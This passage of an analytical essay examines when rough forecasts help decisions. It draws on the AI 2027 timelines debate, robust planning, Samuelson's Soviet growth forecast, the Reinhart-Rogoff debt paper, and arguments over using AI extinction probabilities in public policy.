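Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how the information arrives. For a decision like the translator's, an occasional strong warning is more useful than a faint one every time. A source that always moves her estimate by three points is useless to her when the threshold for retraining is 20%. Another source could supply the same number of bits by leaving her estimate just below 10% almost every time and raising it to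 40% about once in 63 times. She would then retrain and expect to save $10,000, so this source is worth about $160 in advance.

Small updates can also add up. The first forecast raised her estimate from 10% to 13%, and two more independent forecasts of the same strength would raise it to 21%. So she should remember the first forecast, even though it gave her no reason to act.

### Life decisions and AI 2027

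Some people have changed their plans because of AI 2027. titotal, who found many faults in its timelines model, objected to this more than to the model. In physics, titotal wrote, people want a model to have a strong conceptual basis or to match existing data before they use it to make decisions, and this one did neither. titotal declined to offer a replacement because another set of precise dates would only make people overconfident. Instead, titotal advised looking for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast was wrong.

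*The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a 2025 reply, accepts the technical criticism but rejects the advice. A search for the life decisions in question found people moving into AI safety work, saving more, or putting off a doctorate, a house or children. The reply calls these reasonable hedges even if AGI is decades away, because people can recover from them. That is true of delaying a house purchase, but people who put off having children may never have them.

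The reply also treats inaction as a bet. If AGI comes soon, people who did nothing may be unprepared for mass unemployment or worse, and the reply suggests that this mistake would often do more harm than needless preparation. But it notes that needless preparation may be the worse mistake in government, where advisers who raise a false alarm can lose credibility.

Neither side needs AI 2027's dates to be right. titotal's advice assumes that some plans turn out tolerably however AI develops, and that people should worry most about drastic action on a mistaken forecast. The reply assumes that inaction can be just as damaging, and that in policy no single plan may suit both early and late dates. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might work with the present administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise. These made-up scores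 show the influence each plan would have:

| Plan | AGI soon | AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Seek influence now | 10 | 2 |
| Build expertise first | 0 | 8 |
| Do half of each | 4 | 4 |

Seeking influence now has the highest expected score if the chance of AGI soon is above 37.5%, and building expertise does if it is below. Doing half of each never has the highest expected score, but its worst result is 4, compared with 2 and 0 for the others, so a person who mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome would choose it.

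If doing half of each scored 6 instead of 4, it would be best on average for any probability between 25% and 50%. So the disagreement is partly about how much people lose by dividing their effort. That is a factual question about careers and politics, and neither side offers much evidence on it.

### Robust plans need probabilities too

Robust decision-making compares plans across many possible futures and prefers one that does acceptably in all or most of them, even if another would do better in the likeliest future. In a formal version called max-min, the planner states a range of probabilities and picks the plan whose worst expected score within that range is highest. Here are the worst expected scores for the three plans:

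| Chance of AGI soon | Influence now | Expertise first | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| 10% to 40% | 2.8 | **4.8** | 4 |
| 30% to 60% | **4.4** | 3.2 | 4 |

A planner who refuses to name a single probability still has to choose which range of probabilities to take seriously, and each range leads to a different plan. Allowing all probabilities is also a choice with consequences. One participant in the discussion of titotal's critique objected that the advice is hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities are. Another noted that nobody can consider every possible future, so we always have to leave some out.

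A weak forecast can therefore be useful even to a planner who doesn't trust its median, by giving her a reason to include a possibility she had left out. A commenter who had worked in technology forecasting for over a decade ranked AI 2027 in the top 1% of such reports, but warned that people who simply believe these reports' conclusions "tend to have a bad time". Like Karnofsky, the commenter valued such models mainly as tools for analysis.

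titotal's advice is strongest against plans that depend on one date. One campaigner for a pause in AI development describes people who dropped projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They were treating a median as a deadline. The campaigner thinks that a plan is probably too fragile if every small change in the forecasts would overturn it.

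### Two models that people trusted too much

Critics of AI 2027 have cited two cases from economics to show that a bad model can be worse than none.

Paul Samuelson's forecast of Soviet growth is one example. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), Samuelson estimated in the 1961 edition of his textbook that Soviet output was about half of American output and predicted that it would overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. The earliest date was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980, and Samuelson did not acknowledge the earlier failure.

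A reader could have caught the mistake long before 1984. The Soviet economy, starting at half of American output, had to grow about two to three percentage points a year faster than the American one to catch up in 23 to 36 years. At that pace, its output would have reached 72% to 89% of American output by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that American textbooks kept the ratio constant from 1960 to 1980 while saying that the Soviet economy was growing faster, and that they played down the uncertainty in the growth estimates. By the textbooks' own figures, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than Samuelson's model.

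The other case is "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. It reported that 20 advanced economies grew by about 3% to 4% a year on average when public debt was below 90% of GDP, but shrank slightly when debt was higher. In "Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?", Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) used the paper's spreadsheet to recalculate average growth above 90% and got 2.2%. They attributed the difference to a coding error, missing data and the way the 2010 paper weighted its averages.

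People often remember this as the paper that a spreadsheet slip brought down. The slip left out five countries, but Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, show that it had a fairly small effect. The table gives their figures for growth above 90% from 1946 to 2009:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| With the slip corrected | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| With all of their corrections | 1.0% or 2.0% | 1.9% or 2.5% |

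The last row has two values because there are two records of New Zealand's growth after the war. Reinhart and Rogoff defended their claim that median growth is about one point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is below. Compared with countries whose debt was between 60% and 90%, the gap is 1.0 points with one New Zealand series and 0.4 with the other. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the slip but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission.

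Politicians were much less careful with the result. In a 2010 note, Reinhart and Rogoff had compared the 90% line to a speed limit, since the risk of a crash does not jump between 54 and 56 miles an hour. In a 2013 budget plan, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan called their finding "conclusive empirical evidence" and, as Herndon and colleagues note, cited nothing else on how high debt affects growth. Britain's finance minister and the European Commission's top economic official also cited the paper often. The averages could not show that debt slows growth, because recessions also raise debt.

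Neither case proves that anyone would have decided better without the model. Governments that wanted to cut spending might have found another argument, in which case the paper changed only how they justified the cuts. But readers in both cases took a rough result as settled, and Samuelson kept his model after it had failed. Either mistake could lead to worse decisions.

### Keeping a number private

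Perhaps a rough estimate should not be published if readers can't be trusted with it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* took this view of Cotra's report, arguing that it might have had some value as a private exercise but needed too many caveats to publish. The commenter had faced a similar problem in 2015, when estimating the size of the 2025 market for carbon fiber in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than three orders of magnitude, so the commenter persuaded the bosses to publish no figure, explained why in the introduction, and filled the report with a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond to each event.

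For most companies, that was probably more useful than a number in the middle of the range. But even a range as wide as $10 million to $10 billion could settle some decisions, because a company that needed a market of only $5 million could go ahead. The argument is stronger against publishing a single number than against publishing the whole range.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI 2027 model despite its flaws so that readers could see where their dates came from and others could criticize the model and build on it. A critique by titotal led them to correct several mistakes that no outsider could have found in a private estimate.

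Publishing a forecast can also serve purposes other than guiding decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), by a highly ranked forecaster, argues that people start with forecasts and ask how to turn them into better decisions, when they should start with a problem. Someone involved in the yearly AI forecasting surveys replied in a comment on the post's LessWrong version that those surveys are meant to show how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and whose predictions are most accurate, not to produce predictions that are directly useful for important decisions.

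### Extinction probabilities and public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities of extinction from AI in public policy because they find no past cases or theory to support such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they contrast this with extinction from an asteroid impact. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Estimates for AI vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

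To show why a forecaster's record wouldn't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1%. She could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, and they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this flaw with the log score.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect this fault in forecasters who answer many questions about rare events. But they couldn't be sure that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

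Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom without giving them reasons, and that an unexplained hunch is not a reason, even if it is accurate. They prefer forecasts of measurable milestones and policies that help whether the risk is high or low.

One reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. Hickman made a similar point and asked how large the increase would be. She also defended forecasts as a way to track a changing risk. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. This example supports forecasting in general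 more than extinction forecasts, because wars, unlike human extinction, have many precedents.

How reliable a probability must be depends on the threshold for the policy. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that we develop technology within a decade that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Suppose a research program is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, and a burdensome restriction only if it is above 2%. The tournament's median estimates were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Both estimates would justify the research, even if the superforecasters' were almost four times too high. Only the experts' estimate would justify the restriction, so that decision depends on whose estimate is right.

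This reasoning assumes that the restriction would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute that in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and weaken other defenses. If they are right, a higher probability of catastrophe could be a reason to oppose the restriction. People who disagree about whether a policy helps or harms can't settle the matter by agreeing on a probability.

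"AI as Normal Technology" favors policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions are wrong, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But it also recommends promoting open models, with caution, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, a risk the paper acknowledges. That recommendation makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely to arrive soon, so the paper's advice also depends on a rough forecast.

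Their newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), makes the case with less emphasis on probabilities. It proposes that a policy needs stronger justification if it acts before any harm has been shown, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. It also argues that restricting access to the best models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind, and that governments should spend that time strengthening defenses at places such as hospitals and power grids. A forecast of how quickly open models catch up would bear directly on whether to restrict access, and people could check it within a year.
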